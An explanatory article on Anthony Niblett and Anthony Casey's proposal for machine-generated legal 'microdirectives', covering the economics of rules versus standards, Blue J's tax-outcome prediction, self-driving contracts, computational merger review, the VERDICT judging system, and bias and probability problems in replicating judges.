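# Anthony Niblett on self-driving laws and machine-made legal rules

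## Who is Anthony Niblett, and what legal problem does the work address?

Anthony Niblett is a law professor and economist at the University of Toronto who studies how artificial intelligence may change the way people make and apply law. Legislatures and courts now share the job of turning a general aim, such as safe roads, into an exact instruction for one person in one situation. In 2016 and 2017, Niblett and Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed that machines could take over this job. They call these instructions microdirectives. In a self-driving law, humans set the goal and machines produce and update the microdirectives.

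The proposal responds to an old problem in the economics of law. A lawmaker who wants safe driving can set a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, or tell people to "drive reasonably" and leave a judge to decide, after a crash, what that required. The speed limit is a rule, because its precise content is fixed before anyone acts. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, a law in general terms whose exact content a judge supplies afterwards. Drivers know what the speed limit requires, but it is too strict on an empty road in good weather and far too lax in fog. The standard suits both conditions, but drivers can't be sure in advance what it requires. Lawyers have argued for decades about when to use each. Casey and Niblett think technology will make the question obsolete.

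### Career and the founding of Blue J

Niblett trained in both law and economics. His 2024 curriculum vitae, the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Anthony Niblett*, lists degrees in law and commerce from the University of Melbourne (2003) and a doctorate in economics from Harvard (2009). He then spent two years as a fellow at the University of Chicago Law School, a centre of the "law and economics" school of thought, which judges laws by the incentives they create and the costs they impose. He moved to Toronto in 2011 and became a full professor in 2023. The law school's current profile, Jackman Law's *Anthony Niblett*, lists his subjects as contract law, torts, competition policy and the economic analysis of law. Tort law, which covers wrongful injury, depends heavily on the standard of "reasonable care".

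Niblett has held the Donald Harrison Chair in AI and Technology since January 2026 and is its first holder. Donald Harrison, a Toronto law graduate who leads Google's strategic partnerships, funded the chair, according to Haikara (2025) in *Donald Harrison Chair in AI and Technology*. Niblett is also academic advisor to the law school's Future of Law Lab and an affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

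Niblett's first joint article with Casey, in 2014, dealt with a different subject, *qui tam* suits, in which a private whistleblower sues on the government's behalf. He presented their next project, *The Death of Rules and Standards*, at a conference in Rome in July 2015 and at the National Judicial Institute, which trains Canadian judges, in January 2016.

In 2015 Niblett also helped found Blue J, a company that began by making software to predict how courts would decide tax cases. According to Blue J, his co-founders were Benjamin Alarie and Albert Yoon, both colleagues on the Toronto law faculty, and Brett Janssen. Alarie became chief executive, and Janssen is the chief technology officer. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law, Alarie picked tax because it was his own field and "represented a potentially huge market". The company has since moved into tax research with generative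 AI, and in 2025 it raised $167 million. Niblett therefore has a commercial interest in legal prediction as well as an academic one.

His public views have stayed close to the early papers. In 2019 he gave a TEDx talk titled "Why We Should Not Fear 'Machines' in the Legal System". In 2025 he told Haikara that he and his colleagues had foreseen a world in which people learn immediately whether their actions are lawful. But he also asked where instant legal advice from a machine ends and an instant ruling begins. He said that law students must learn how legal reasoning works, since law is more than a "button-pushing exercise".

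### Why inconsistent judges matter

Before he wrote about machines, Niblett studied judges, mostly with statistics. In a 2010 article, he examined whether judges cherry-pick precedents (the earlier decisions that courts follow) to justify results they reached on other grounds. He also published a study that year with the federal judge Richard Posner and the economist Andrei Shleifer on how a legal rule evolves. *Tracking Inconsistent Judicial Behavior* and *Case-by-Case Adjudication and the Path of the Law* appeared in 2013, and in 2015 Niblett and Yoon published a study of dissent among judges.

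These questions matter for the later proposal because a standard works only as well as the judges who interpret it. Suppose two judges in the same courthouse read "reasonable precautions" differently. Two factories that behave identically then get different verdicts, which is unfair to one of them. The disagreement does more harm to factories that never go to court. Their lawyers can't tell them which judge they would face, so a cautious owner spends too much on precautions and a bold one spends too little. Disputes also become harder to settle, since each side can hope for the friendlier judge.

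Making law one case at a time creates another problem, because a court answers only the question in front of it. If a judge holds that a factory should have used a sealed container for 200 litres of solvent, the owner of a factory with 50 litres learns only a little from the ruling. The law develops slowly, in the order in which people happen to sue, and a question that nobody litigates stays open however many people need the answer.

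In principle, precedent should make a standard more predictable. Each decision clarifies the standard a little more, until after enough cases it works much like a rule and lawyers can look up the answer. But this depends on judges following one another. If they pick the precedents that suit them, or disagree, the hundredth case may be as hard to predict as the tenth, and society keeps bearing the burdens of a standard without ever getting the certainty of a rule.

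Judicial discretion also has benefits. A judge who departs from an earlier decision may have noticed a fact that makes the new case different, and a statistical study whose data leave out that fact can mistake the departure for inconsistency. Lawmakers therefore need to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of discretion against the drawbacks of the alternatives.

### Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards

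The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow supplied the usual way of making that comparison. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that the two forms of law differ in when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content *ex ante*, before people act, while a standard gets its content *ex post*, after they have acted. In either case, somebody has to figure out what the law should require. Deciding that a certain solvent needs a sealed container takes the same sort of investigation whether a regulator does it in advance or a court does it at trial.

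The timing determines who pays. With a rule, the lawmaker pays once, up front, for the research and drafting. Firms can then read what their duties are, and courts need only check whether they complied. A standard such as "dispose of waste responsibly" is cheap to enact because it takes little work to write. The expense comes later and recurs, as each firm pays a lawyer to guess how a court would rule and each court hears experts on what was responsible.

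How often a situation arises therefore matters a great deal. If thousands of firms pour away the same solvent every week, it would be wasteful for each firm, and then each court, to work out the answer afresh. With a rule, the question only has to be investigated once. If a situation is rare, or every instance is different, most of the effort that goes into a detailed rule is wasted on cases that never arise, and it takes less effort to wait until a case comes up.

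Vague laws also affect behaviour. Advice about them is expensive, so some people will go without it and act on a guess. The law then fails to guide them, even if the court that later hears their case reaches the ideal answer. A slightly wrong rule that is easy to look up can therefore produce better conduct than a standard that judges apply perfectly.

Critics often say that rules fit badly. They are overinclusive when they catch harmless conduct and underinclusive when they miss harmful conduct. A speed limit, for example, can prohibit safe driving on a clear road and allow dangerous driving in fog. Kaplow pointed out that this complaint confuses a law's timing with its level of detail. A lawmaker can write a rule with a different speed for every kind of road and weather, and a judge applying a standard need not consider every circumstance. Rules tend to be crude because detail is hard to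 work out in advance and hard for people to learn, not because rules are inherently crude. Casey and Niblett see an opportunity here, because a rule could be as finely tailored as any standard if detail became much easier to work out and learn.

In its basic form, the analysis assumes that the relevant costs are publicly known, although a factory usually knows far better than its regulator what safe disposal would cost. It also assumes that people rationally calculate how to respond to the law, which behavioural research gives reason to doubt.

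### An illustrative example: waste disposal

Suppose a regulator is choosing between a standard, "dispose of chemical waste with reasonable care", and a precise rule that specifies the container, the temperature and the site. In this invented example, the rule costs $500,000 to research and write, while the standard, for simplicity, costs nothing to enact. Once the rule exists, it saves $1,000 per case compared with the standard, because firms need less advice and courts need less time.

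The rule pays for itself once the savings have covered the cost of writing it:

500,000 ÷ 1,000 = 500 cases.

With fewer than 500 cases the standard is cheaper, and with more than 500 the rule is.

Now add error. Suppose the rule fits some factories badly, making some of them buy containers they don't need and letting others get away with a dangerous method. Averaged over all cases, this poor fit costs $400 per case more than whatever mistakes courts would make under the standard. The net saving drops to $600, and the break-even point moves:

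500,000 ÷ (1,000 − 400) ≈ 833 cases.

A misfit of $400 per case raises the number of cases needed to recover the half-million-dollar outlay by two thirds. If the misfit reached $1,000 per case, the rule would never recover the outlay, however often people used it. The result also depends on how long the rule lasts. If a new chemical process made the rule obsolete after 600 cases, a well-fitting rule would have come out $100,000 ahead, and the badly fitting one $140,000 behind.

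The regulator could also pay for a better rule. If another $200,000 of research added enough detail to remove the misfit, the detailed rule would cost $700,000, save the full $1,000 per case and break even at 700 cases, sooner than the crude rule. With these numbers, the crude rule is never the best choice. The regulator should keep the standard below 700 cases and choose the detailed rule above 700. If the extra research cost $2 million instead, the crude rule would be the best choice from about 833 to 5,000 cases.

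Inconsistent judges make a standard more expensive relative to a rule. Suppose unpredictable verdicts add $250 per case to the costs already counted for the standard. The well-fitting $500,000 rule then saves $1,250 per case and recovers its cost after 400 cases instead of 500. The less consistent the judges are, the sooner it makes sense to replace their discretion with a rule. Niblett's early research was, in effect, about how large this added cost is.

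### The claim that the trade-off will disappear

In the example, the regulator must pay early for precision, pay later for flexibility, or accept a poor fit. Casey and Niblett argue that this tradeoff exists because information is expensive, and that it is getting cheaper. If a machine can predict which precautions would best serve the lawmaker's goal in each situation, adding detail to the law no longer costs $200,000 each time. If it can also send the answer to the factory at the moment of disposal, the factory doesn't have to pay a lawyer to interpret the law or read an impossibly long rulebook. The costs of rule-writing, legal advice and poor fit would all fall, and a law could be as clear as a rule and as adaptable as a standard.

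Casey went further in the Coase Lecture, the University of Chicago Law School's annual introduction to law and economics. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Casey argued that the distinction between rules and standards never had a coherent unifying principle, and that new technology was making this more evident.

Two papers make the argument. *Self-Driving Laws* appeared in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in 2016. *The Death of Rules and Standards* had circulated as a working paper since November 2015 but was not published until 2017, in the *Indiana Law Journal*. (Niblett's curriculum vitae calls it the *Indiana Law Review*, which is a different journal.) In the working paper, Casey and Niblett (2015) treat the personalized default rules that big data had already made possible as a small part of a much larger trend towards law that fits its context. They predict that as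 this trend continues, "the fundamental cost trade-off between rules and standards will disappear".

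## How would a self-driving law work?

The name comes from a comparison with self-driving cars, which Casey and Niblett (2017) spell out in *Self-Driving Contracts*. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses a destination. The car sets the speed, lane and direction, and adjusts them for traffic or bad weather. Under a self-driving law, the legislature chooses the goal and a machine works out what each person must do to achieve it.

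### From a goal to a command

Suppose the law concerns driving speed. The legislature first states an objective, such as quick travel with few crashes, and how much weight each part gets. A model trained on driving data then predicts how long the trip would take and how likely a crash would be at each possible speed, given the road, the weather and the driver. The system selects the speed with the best predicted result and shows it on the dashboard. When it starts to rain, the predictions change and so does the displayed speed. The statute stays the same because it contains only the objective.

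Casey and Niblett describe the machine's output as a "vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". The computer can work out a command when a driver needs it, using a method that lawmakers fixed beforehand, so nobody has to write out the full catalogue and no driver ever sees it.

The commands could be very specific. In *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, Eliot (2020) quotes two examples from Casey and Niblett. The first is a speed limit of 51.2 miles an hour, set for one driver in one set of conditions. The second is a doctor who is considering surgery. Today the doctor must act as a reasonable doctor would, and a court may decide years later what that meant. With a microdirective, the system would compare the patient's likely outcomes with and without the operation, and the doctor would know what the law required before deciding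 whether to operate.

The surgery is a harder case than the speed limit. Surgeons don't choose their patients at random, so differences in outcomes between people who had an operation and people who didn't may reflect differences between the patients rather than effects of the surgery. Patients also disagree about how much pain or risk they would accept for a longer life. Casey and Niblett were confident early on partly because they expected computing power to grow more than a trillionfold by the end of the century if past trends held. More computing power makes a large catalogue easier to handle, but it doesn't show how untreated patients would have fared with treatment.

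Casey and Niblett gave a simpler example in 2019, using a road junction. A yield sign works like a standard, since drivers must judge when it is safe to go. A stop sign is a clumsy rule, since it makes drivers stop even when no other car is in sight. A traffic light gives more specific instructions, and a smart traffic light, which responds to data on the traffic around it, comes close to a microdirective. Its program may depend on the time of day, the weather and the position of every nearby car. A driver could not read all that at the wheel, but only has to see whether the light is green.

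The traffic light is also an unusually easy case, because it has very few commands to choose from and gives the same one to everybody in the lane. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, offers a present-day example from copyright. It describes takedown notices, which copyright owners send to websites to have particular items removed under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. These notices are specific, but they are sent after somebody has posted the material, and by the party who wants it gone. A self-driving copyright law would also have to give some weight to the interests of the person who posted it.

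Casey and Niblett expect personalized law to appear first in areas where a machine can gather the relevant facts easily, process them in time and reduce the result to a simple message. Their candidates include tax, securities law, workplace safety, and food and drug regulation.

### Why the objective must be precise

People can obey a law without knowing what it is for. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour might prevent crashes, reduce pollution or keep traffic moving, and legislators can vote for it without agreeing on which of these goals matters. A rule to "drive reasonably" leaves drivers and judges to decide which goals matter. A computer that has to choose between speeds needs some way to score them, so somebody must first decide what the law is for.

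In 2019 Casey and Niblett pointed out that a machine would produce perverse outcomes if lawmakers set its objective carelessly. A machine told only to minimize accidents would set the speed limit at zero, whereas a human official given the same instruction would assume that people still needed to get to work. Casey and Niblett cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom on such outcomes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

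A small model with invented numbers shows what a fuller objective involves. Suppose a driver is making a 60-mile trip at a speed of v miles an hour, and lawmakers value the driver's time at $20 an hour. The trip takes 60/v hours, so the time costs 1200/v dollars. Suppose also that the expected cost of accidents rises with the square of the speed, and call it kv², where k is larger on more dangerous roads. The total cost of the trip is then

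C(v) = 1200/v + kv².

Driving one mile an hour faster saves about 1200/v² dollars of time and adds about 2kv dollars of accident cost. The best speed is the one at which these are equal:

1200/v² = 2kv, so v³ = 600/k.

On a dry road with k = 0.003, v³ is 200,000 and the best speed is about 58 miles an hour. If rain doubles the danger, so that k = 0.006, the best speed falls to about 46. If lawmakers forget to count time, only kv² remains, and the cost is lowest at a speed of zero.

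If the value of time doubles to $40 an hour, the best speed on the dry road rises to about 74 miles an hour, although the road is exactly as dangerous as before. In the rain it is 58, the same as on a dry road with time at $20, so a driver who sees "58" on the dashboard can't tell what value the government has put on an hour. If lawmakers also add 0.001v² for exhaust fumes, the dry-road speed with time at $20 drops from 58 to 53.

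A machine can use crash records to help estimate how often people crash at a given speed, but not to determine how many hours of saved travel would justify one more death, and k depends on both. The value of time is just as contentious. If the system valued time at each driver's wage, someone who earned $40 an hour could legally drive at 74 on a dry road, while someone who earned $20 would have to stay at 58. An economist might call this efficient, but many voters would call it outrageous. More driving data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the weights are political choices.

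The model also suggests that very fine detail may not be worth much. If everyone drove at a fixed limit of 55 miles an hour, each trip in dry weather would cost only 11 cents more than at the best speed. In rain it would cost $1.19 more, but a sign reading "55, or 45 in rain" would remove nearly all of that loss. Tailoring is useful when conditions differ in too many important ways to list on a sign. The accuracy of the machine's estimates also limits precision. The model would produce a limit of 51.2 if k were about 0.00447, but a 10 per cent error in k would change the limit by more than one and a half miles an hour. To justify the digit after the decimal point, the machine would have to estimate accident costs to within about half a per cent.

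Casey and Niblett accept that lawmakers would have to supply the weights, and argue that lawmakers already make such judgments without admitting it. Stating the weights openly would let voters object to them, but it would also make some laws harder to pass, since a vague purpose often helps legislators compromise. Criminal sentencing is one of their difficult cases because people disagree about whether it should deter crime or give offenders the punishment they deserve, and a system designed for one aim would need different facts from a system designed for the other. Casey and Niblett think that traditional lawmaking may survive in such areas, and that disagreement over objectives is likely to be the biggest obstacle to personalized law. Lawmakers could avoid choosing weights by training a machine to copy past judgments, but the machine would reproduce whatever weights the judges had used.

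### When people learn what the law requires

A speed limit helps only if the driver receives it before the bend. A company planning a factory may want an answer months ahead and would rather request it. Early disclosure works well in both cases because most recipients want to comply, or at least to avoid a crash.

Tax is different because if the government tells people exactly where the line is, some will rearrange their affairs to stay just on the right side of it while defeating the law's purpose. A standard such as "behave reasonably" makes this harder, but it lets the government change its mind afterwards and penalize someone who acted in good faith. Casey and Niblett suggest a compromise based on an idea that the law professor Saul Levmore explored in 1999. The government would fix the directive in advance but reveal it only after the taxpayer has acted. Taxpayers would then have to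 follow the spirit of the law because they couldn't search the directive for loopholes.

This protects the government from evasion, but honest taxpayers still don't know what they owe when they make a decision. Casey and Niblett would therefore use delayed disclosure only where evasion is a bigger worry than uncertainty. Even then, a large accounting firm could use the results of thousands of clients' returns to work out roughly where the line falls. The government also couldn't offer to answer hypothetical questions, since anyone could find the line by asking enough of them.

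Fixing the directive in advance is also meant to restrain the government. When a judge decides what a standard requires only after the event, the state can punish people it dislikes, or call a decision careless merely because it turned out badly. A program that lawmakers have already fixed leaves less room for this, because the answer exists before anyone knows who will benefit from it. In the case of contracts, Casey and Niblett compare the arrangement to a set of sealed envelopes, each marked with the event that would allow someone to open it.

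A self-driving law can bind the government in advance and still change by the minute if the formula stays fixed while the facts that go into it vary. In the speed model, rain changes k, and the same equation gives the driver a lower limit. But if the machine also learns from experience, the equation itself may change between one driver and the next. Casey and Niblett reply that the outcome is still predetermined as long as the information the machine learned from counts as part of the circumstances. That is true of any computer program, but it offers little protection to someone who can't foresee what the machine will learn. A government that wanted to bind itself more firmly could freeze the model for a year at a time and accept that it would be slightly out of date. It would also have to limit officials' power to override the machine, because they could use that power to change a predetermined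 outcome.

### Self-driving contracts

Casey and Niblett think the same technology will be used in private contracts before it is used in public law, partly because people are more wary of constant monitoring by the government than by companies they do business with. In a self-driving contract, the parties agree only on a broad objective. Software later turns it into specific terms, using information that arrives after they sign. In the extreme case, the parties agree at the start only on the outcome they want and how to divide the gains. The software sets everything else, and a party who disobeys its directives breaches the contract.

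Suppose two companies agree to merge and each promises to help complete the deal. In an ordinary contract, they would have to choose between a rigid list of required steps and a vague promise of "reasonable efforts". In a self-driving contract, they would agree to complete the merger if it made them better off overall, and they would use software to find out at each stage which steps were worth their cost.

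Prediction and communication technology would make this affordable, as in public law. The contract also depends on monitoring to establish whether an event has happened and whether the parties followed the software's directions. Public microdirectives need monitoring too. The speed limit on the dashboard, for example, requires a system that tracks where the car is and identifies who is driving it.

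A self-driving contract works out what its terms are, and a court still has to enforce them if someone refuses to comply. People often confuse it with a "smart contract", which carries out terms the parties have already fixed and usually runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. For example, a smart contract might release a payment when a shipment arrives, without a bank or a court. One contract could both set terms and carry them out, by calculating a fair price for the shipment and then paying it automatically.

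In 2017 Casey and Niblett said that fully self-driving contracts did not yet exist, but pointed to early versions in pricing. Some car insurers had for years offered customers a device that recorded how fast, how far and when they drove, and adjusted the premium to match. Airbnb's automatic rents and Uber's surge prices are looser examples. These cases show that people will accept prices set by an algorithm, at least when they can walk away. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that the insurance programs changed only future prices and let drivers opt out. Following a machine's instructions in the middle of a merger is a much bigger commitment.

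Casey and Niblett defend contracts whose terms aren't known at signing by pointing out that people already sign such contracts all the time. Companies sign agreements hundreds of pages long that nobody fully understands, and a promise of "reasonable efforts" leaves the details to the judge or arbitrator who will hear the dispute. The comparison is fair for two large companies with good lawyers. It is weaker for a consumer whose insurer also supplies the software, because a judge doesn't work for the insurer. Casey and Niblett themselves regard the choice of software provider as the central legal problem.

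### Computational merger review

Their most detailed application in public law is to merger review, in which the government decides whether to let two companies merge. Casey and Niblett (2021), in *Micro-Directives and Computational Merger Review*, start from the American system, which uses a rule and then a standard. The rule requires companies to notify the authorities of certain mergers. In 2021, with some exceptions, these were deals worth more than $368 million, and deals worth between $92 million and $368 million if the companies themselves were large enough. The authorities then apply the standard, which prohibits mergers that may "substantially" lessen competition.

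The notification rule is easy to follow, but it catches many harmless deals and can miss harmful ones. Over two decades, the authorities received an average of more than 1,600 notifications a year. They cleared about 97 per cent without asking for more information and challenged about 2 per cent, or some 32 deals a year. Yet a company could buy its only local competitor for $90 million without notifying them. The high clearance rate suggests that deal size is a poor guide to which mergers will harm customers. The rule may still do some good, since companies may drop their worst proposals because they know they would have to report them.

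Casey and Niblett propose training a model on the effects of past mergers to identify harmful deals more accurately than a dollar threshold does. In the most ambitious version, companies would enter their information and learn almost immediately whether they could merge. The system would catch small, harmful deals and spare large, harmless ones the 30-day waiting period.

Such a model would have to learn from incomplete examples, because the authorities can study what happened to prices after a merger they allowed but never see what would have followed one they blocked. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their markets in whatever way won approval. Casey and Niblett regard most problems of data, technology and trust as surmountable, and again see the objective as the main difficulty. American authorities say that they protect consumer welfare, a phrase with several interpretations.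 Critics want them to consider inequality, privacy, free speech or the health of democracy as well. Suppose a merger would lower prices by 3 per cent and give one company the personal data of most households in the country. Officials can now debate that deal when it arrives, but to give the companies an instant answer they would have to decide beforehand how much privacy a 3 per cent price cut is worth.

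## Can machines reproduce or improve judges' decisions?

A machine can help with a legal decision by predicting what a judge would decide, such as whether a tax court would treat a courier as an employee. It can also predict the consequences of a decision, such as whether a defendant released on bail will come back for trial. Judges can be wrong, and a program that copied them perfectly would copy their mistakes. One that predicts consequences could do better than the judges, provided lawmakers have said what counts as a good result.

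Lawmakers who can't agree on an objective can instead copy judges, an approach called judicial replication. The line between employees and independent contractors, for example, affects tax revenue, unemployment and fairness to workers, and a legislature could argue for years about how to weigh these effects. If people are broadly content with where judges have drawn the line, a machine can learn it from past decisions. Casey and Niblett expect the machine to apply it more evenly than the judges did, since one eccentric judge has little influence on a model trained on hundreds of cases.

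### How Blue J predicted tax cases

Alarie, Niblett and Yoon described their early work on such predictions in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Outcomes in Tax Law* (2016). The employment question shows how the method works. Canadian courts have no formula for deciding who is an employee. They consider what both sides intended, how much control the company had, who owned the equipment, whether the worker could make a profit or a loss, and how far the worker was part of the business. Researchers read past decisions and record these facts and the outcome of each case. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, then finds the combinations of facts that tend to go with each outcome. A lawyer can then enter the same kinds of facts about a new worker and get a probability that a court would call that person an employee.

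Blue J built similar models for American tax law. One covered the statute that can make people personally liable for payroll taxes their company withheld but never handed over. Blue J trained it on the facts and outcomes of more than 400 court decisions. Blue J's *Beyond Predictions* reports an accuracy of over 90 per cent across several areas of tax law.

Blue J reports in *Worker Classification in the Gig Economy* that its model agreed with the courts 97 per cent of the time, but that figure covers its entire database of decisions. A model can do well on cases it has already seen by fitting their quirks, so it is better to test it on decisions held back from training. Blue J says in *How do financial risk factors affect debt vs equity determinations* that it did predict unseen cases when it modelled whether courts would treat a financial instrument as debt or equity. Even then, the score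 means little without a baseline. If taxpayers lose 85 per cent of cases on some question, a program that always answers "the taxpayer loses" is 85 per cent accurate.

The facts also come from judges. A judge who has decided that a courier is an employee tends to write an opinion that stresses the courier's fixed hours and company van. Casey and Niblett have cited work by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer suggesting that readers shouldn't trust the summaries of facts in written opinions. A lawyer who uses the program before trial has messier facts, some of them in dispute, so the program may do worse in practice than it did on the published cases.

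### From classifiers to language models

These classifiers are now mostly of historical interest. Each answered a single question, so researchers had to build a new one for every new question. In an interview with Canadian Lawyer in early 2023, Alarie called them "islands of predictability" with "a lot of ocean in between". Blue J had dozens of them for tax and several for employment law, and Canadian government departments used one to predict the appropriate penalty for an employee's misconduct. The company's new product, Ask Blue J, would combine a large language model with legal materials and the existing predictors. It would answer almost any question and show its sources so that lawyers could check the answer.

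Investors liked the change, and two American venture capital firms led the $167 million financing of August 2025, by which time annual sales had passed 20 million Canadian dollars. Jackman Law's *U of T spinout led by Benjamin Alarie raises $167-million* (2025) quotes a Globe and Mail report that by December 2024 the product answered questions within ten seconds and was more than 95 per cent accurate. The report doesn't mention an independent test. The accuracy figure also measures something different from the old classifiers' scores, because a research tool can correctly describe the law on a disputed question without predicting who would win.

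The best recent independent evidence on prediction comes from a study of the US Supreme Court. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of decisions, filings and oral arguments and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 74 per cent of the justices' votes and 82 per cent of case outcomes, compared with a little over 70 per cent on both for earlier algorithms. A crowd of human forecasters did better than the model on votes (80 per cent) but worse on outcomes (76 per cent).

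The court decides only about 60 argued cases a term, so the model beats the crowd by only about four cases a term, and Stiglitz urges caution for that reason. The model's probability estimates are more useful for Niblett's purposes than its lead. Outcomes it gives a 75 per cent chance happen about 75 per cent of the time, so a lawyer could use the estimates to help decide whether to settle.

But the model does well partly because it has learned how particular judges behave, for example that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor criticizes the party defending the lower court's decision. Its predictions also improve considerably with information from oral argument, which takes place long after the people in the case acted. A microdirective has to reach people before they act, when nobody knows what the judges will ask. The model is most accurate on cases decided in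 June, which are often the most controversial of the term, and it predicts about 90 per cent of their outcomes correctly. Stiglitz attributes this to votes that follow ideology and other regular patterns, so a machine that replicated those decisions would consistently apply the justices' politics.

### VERDICT and learned microdirectives

A Chinese research team has built a working system that uses Casey and Niblett's idea of microdirectives. In *VERDICT*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to imitate a panel of judges in criminal cases. One agent extracts the facts, another finds relevant statutes, and a third drafts a decision. A supervisor agent checks the draft against past cases and a store of microdirectives, and can send it back for up to three rounds of revision. Another agent, acting as presiding judge, then gives the verdict.

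The system writes its own microdirectives. Once it has collected enough similar cases that it decided correctly, a language model summarizes what they have in common as a short instruction. It then compares cases that fall under the same statute but differ in their reasoning, and adds conditions and exceptions. The system gains confidence in instructions that keep proving useful and deletes the rest.

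In one test case, a man at a public barbecue stall hit a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger had looked at him. A simpler model chose the charge of intentional injury based on the minor injury. VERDICT's first draft had the same charge, but the supervisor found a microdirective on people who vent their anger in public places and rejected the draft. The final verdict was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", the same as the real court's.

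Liao and colleagues used a standard set of 134,739 Chinese cases, called CAIL2018, and a new set of 8,199 cases decided after January 1, 2025, called CJO2025. The underlying language models predate the new cases and so can't have memorized them. On CAIL2018, VERDICT chose the right article of the criminal law 85.4 per cent of the time, the right charge 82.4 per cent and the right band of prison term 39.8 per cent. The results on CJO2025 show how much the microdirectives contributed:

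| System | Law article (% correct) | Charge (% correct) | Prison term (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 90.6 | 85.8 | 45.7 |
| VERDICT without microdirectives | 88.5 | 84.3 | 45.1 |
| VERDICT without past cases or microdirectives | 86.6 | 81.3 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with statute search | 83.0 | 81.4 | 35.4 |

The microdirectives helped only slightly, adding about 170 correct law articles in 8,199 cases and barely affecting prison terms. The system got the prison term wrong more than half the time, and sentencing is where Chinese judges have the most discretion. The new cases may also have been easier, since the team kept only laws and charges that appear in CAIL2018 and so excluded any new offence. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

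VERDICT also leaves out much of what Casey and Niblett proposed. In their proposal, microdirectives come from a goal set by lawmakers and reach citizens before they act. VERDICT draws its microdirectives from past judgments and gives them to a simulated judge after the crime. It tests whether a machine can replicate judges' decisions, and the team recommends that human judges review all its output.

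### Where copying judges breaks down

In 2019 Casey and Niblett listed four limits on using machines to replicate judges' decisions, and better models don't remove any of them. One is that a law's purpose can change. A model trained on judges' decisions about couriers with company vans will apply those judges' priorities to people who find work through an app, even if the legislature now cares more about protecting such workers. Someone has to notice the change and either discard old cases or give the model a new objective.

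Replicating judges' decisions also requires many past cases. Canadian courts have decided thousands of dismissal disputes, but many legal questions reach a court only once a decade, and a model can learn little from so few decisions.

A successful model makes this shortage worse. If both sides can predict the result, they have less reason to go to court, and if the machine decides the cases that remain, judges stop producing new examples. The law then stays as it was when the training data ended. Stiglitz worries especially about claims that would probably lose under current law but could persuade a court to change it. Accurate prediction discourages these claims most, and the legal system needs some of them to adapt.

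The remaining limit is that a model can inherit judges' biases. It dilutes one judge's prejudice, but if most judges share a prejudice, the model will reproduce it as if it were part of the law. Niblett has examined this possibility using real cases.

### Gender and notice of dismissal

Canadian employers who dismiss someone without cause must give reasonable notice or pay the person for the notice period. Courts set the length of that period based mainly on the type of job, the length of service, the employee's age and the chance of finding similar work. An earlier study by the business professor Kenneth Thornicroft covered 132 appeal decisions, only 27 of them involving women, and found that women received about a month and a half less notice than comparable men. An algorithm trained on such decisions would reproduce the difference.

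Niblett (2020), in *Algorithms as Legal Decisions*, repeated the analysis with 1,728 decisions from 1997 to 2019, including 562 with female plaintiffs. Analysts at Blue J helped assemble the data. The average award was just over ten months, and women again received about a month and a half less than men. But the women were also younger, earned less and had worked for their employers for less time. Once Niblett controlled for these and other relevant facts, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he restricted the data to appeals from Thornicroft's period and used Thornicroft's method, he largely reproduced the earlier result, so the different finding seems to come from the larger and more detailed dataset.

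Niblett doesn't conclude that the law is free of bias. Judges give longer notice to managers and, in most versions of his analysis, shorter notice to clerical workers, and 110 of the 127 clerical workers in the data were women. Judges also give longer notice to people with higher pay. Women in the data earned $62,521 a year on average and men earned $102,292, and in Niblett's model a pay difference of that size is associated with about 0.6 months of extra notice. Damages are the notice period multiplied by pay, so higher pay increases them both directly and through longer notice. A woman on the average female salary with ten months' notice would receive about $52,000. An otherwise similar man on the average male salary would receive about $90,000, including about $5,000 from the longer notice.

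Removing gender from the algorithm's inputs would therefore achieve very little. The algorithm would still learn that clerical jobs get shorter notice, because judges say openly that the type of job matters. If that is a good reason, the awards are fair to men and women in the same job. But it may reflect a low opinion of work that women usually do, in which case the statistical controls hide the bias by treating it as a legitimate factor. More data can't settle which is true, because the answer depends on what the law should reward. Court records also leave out people who never sued, and women may be less likely to sue.

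### The 60 per cent puzzle

Even an unbiased and accurate prediction leaves a problem, because models produce probabilities and courts usually have to say yes or no. Suppose a claimant seeks $100,000, that 60 per cent of judges would find the defendant liable, and that chance decides which judge hears the case. The claim is then worth

0.6 × 100,000 = $60,000,

and if both sides know the odds, they will probably settle for something near that. Now suppose a machine replaces the judges and always follows the majority. The claimant is certain to win, so the claim is worth $100,000. A claimant with a 40 per cent chance, who could have settled for about $40,000, gets nothing. The machine has predicted the judges perfectly and changed the law anyway.

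The total paid might stay the same. With 100 claims of each kind, the judges would make 60 awards in one group and 40 in the other, while the machine would make 100 in the first and none in the second. But the payments would be divided differently among defendants. A company whose working practices led only to claims with a 40 per cent chance of success before the judges would have paid, on average, 40 cents for each dollar claimed. If the machine decided, the company would pay nothing and would have little reason to become more careful.

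The machine could instead award every claimant in the 60 per cent group $60,000. This would leave settlements unchanged but alter legal doctrine, since courts normally award full damages or none. Even a defendant with a 5 per cent chance of losing would always pay something. Or the machine could hold a lottery and find 60 per cent of these defendants liable for the full amount. This comes closest to the present system, in which the choice of judge is already a sort of lottery, but Casey and Niblett suspect that people would dislike it more if a computer did it openly.

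Casey and Niblett first compared several ways of assisting or automating judges in *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (2020). In *Problems with Probability* (2023), they conclude that no method of turning predicted outcomes into decisions is obviously correct, though they think following the majority is a bad method.

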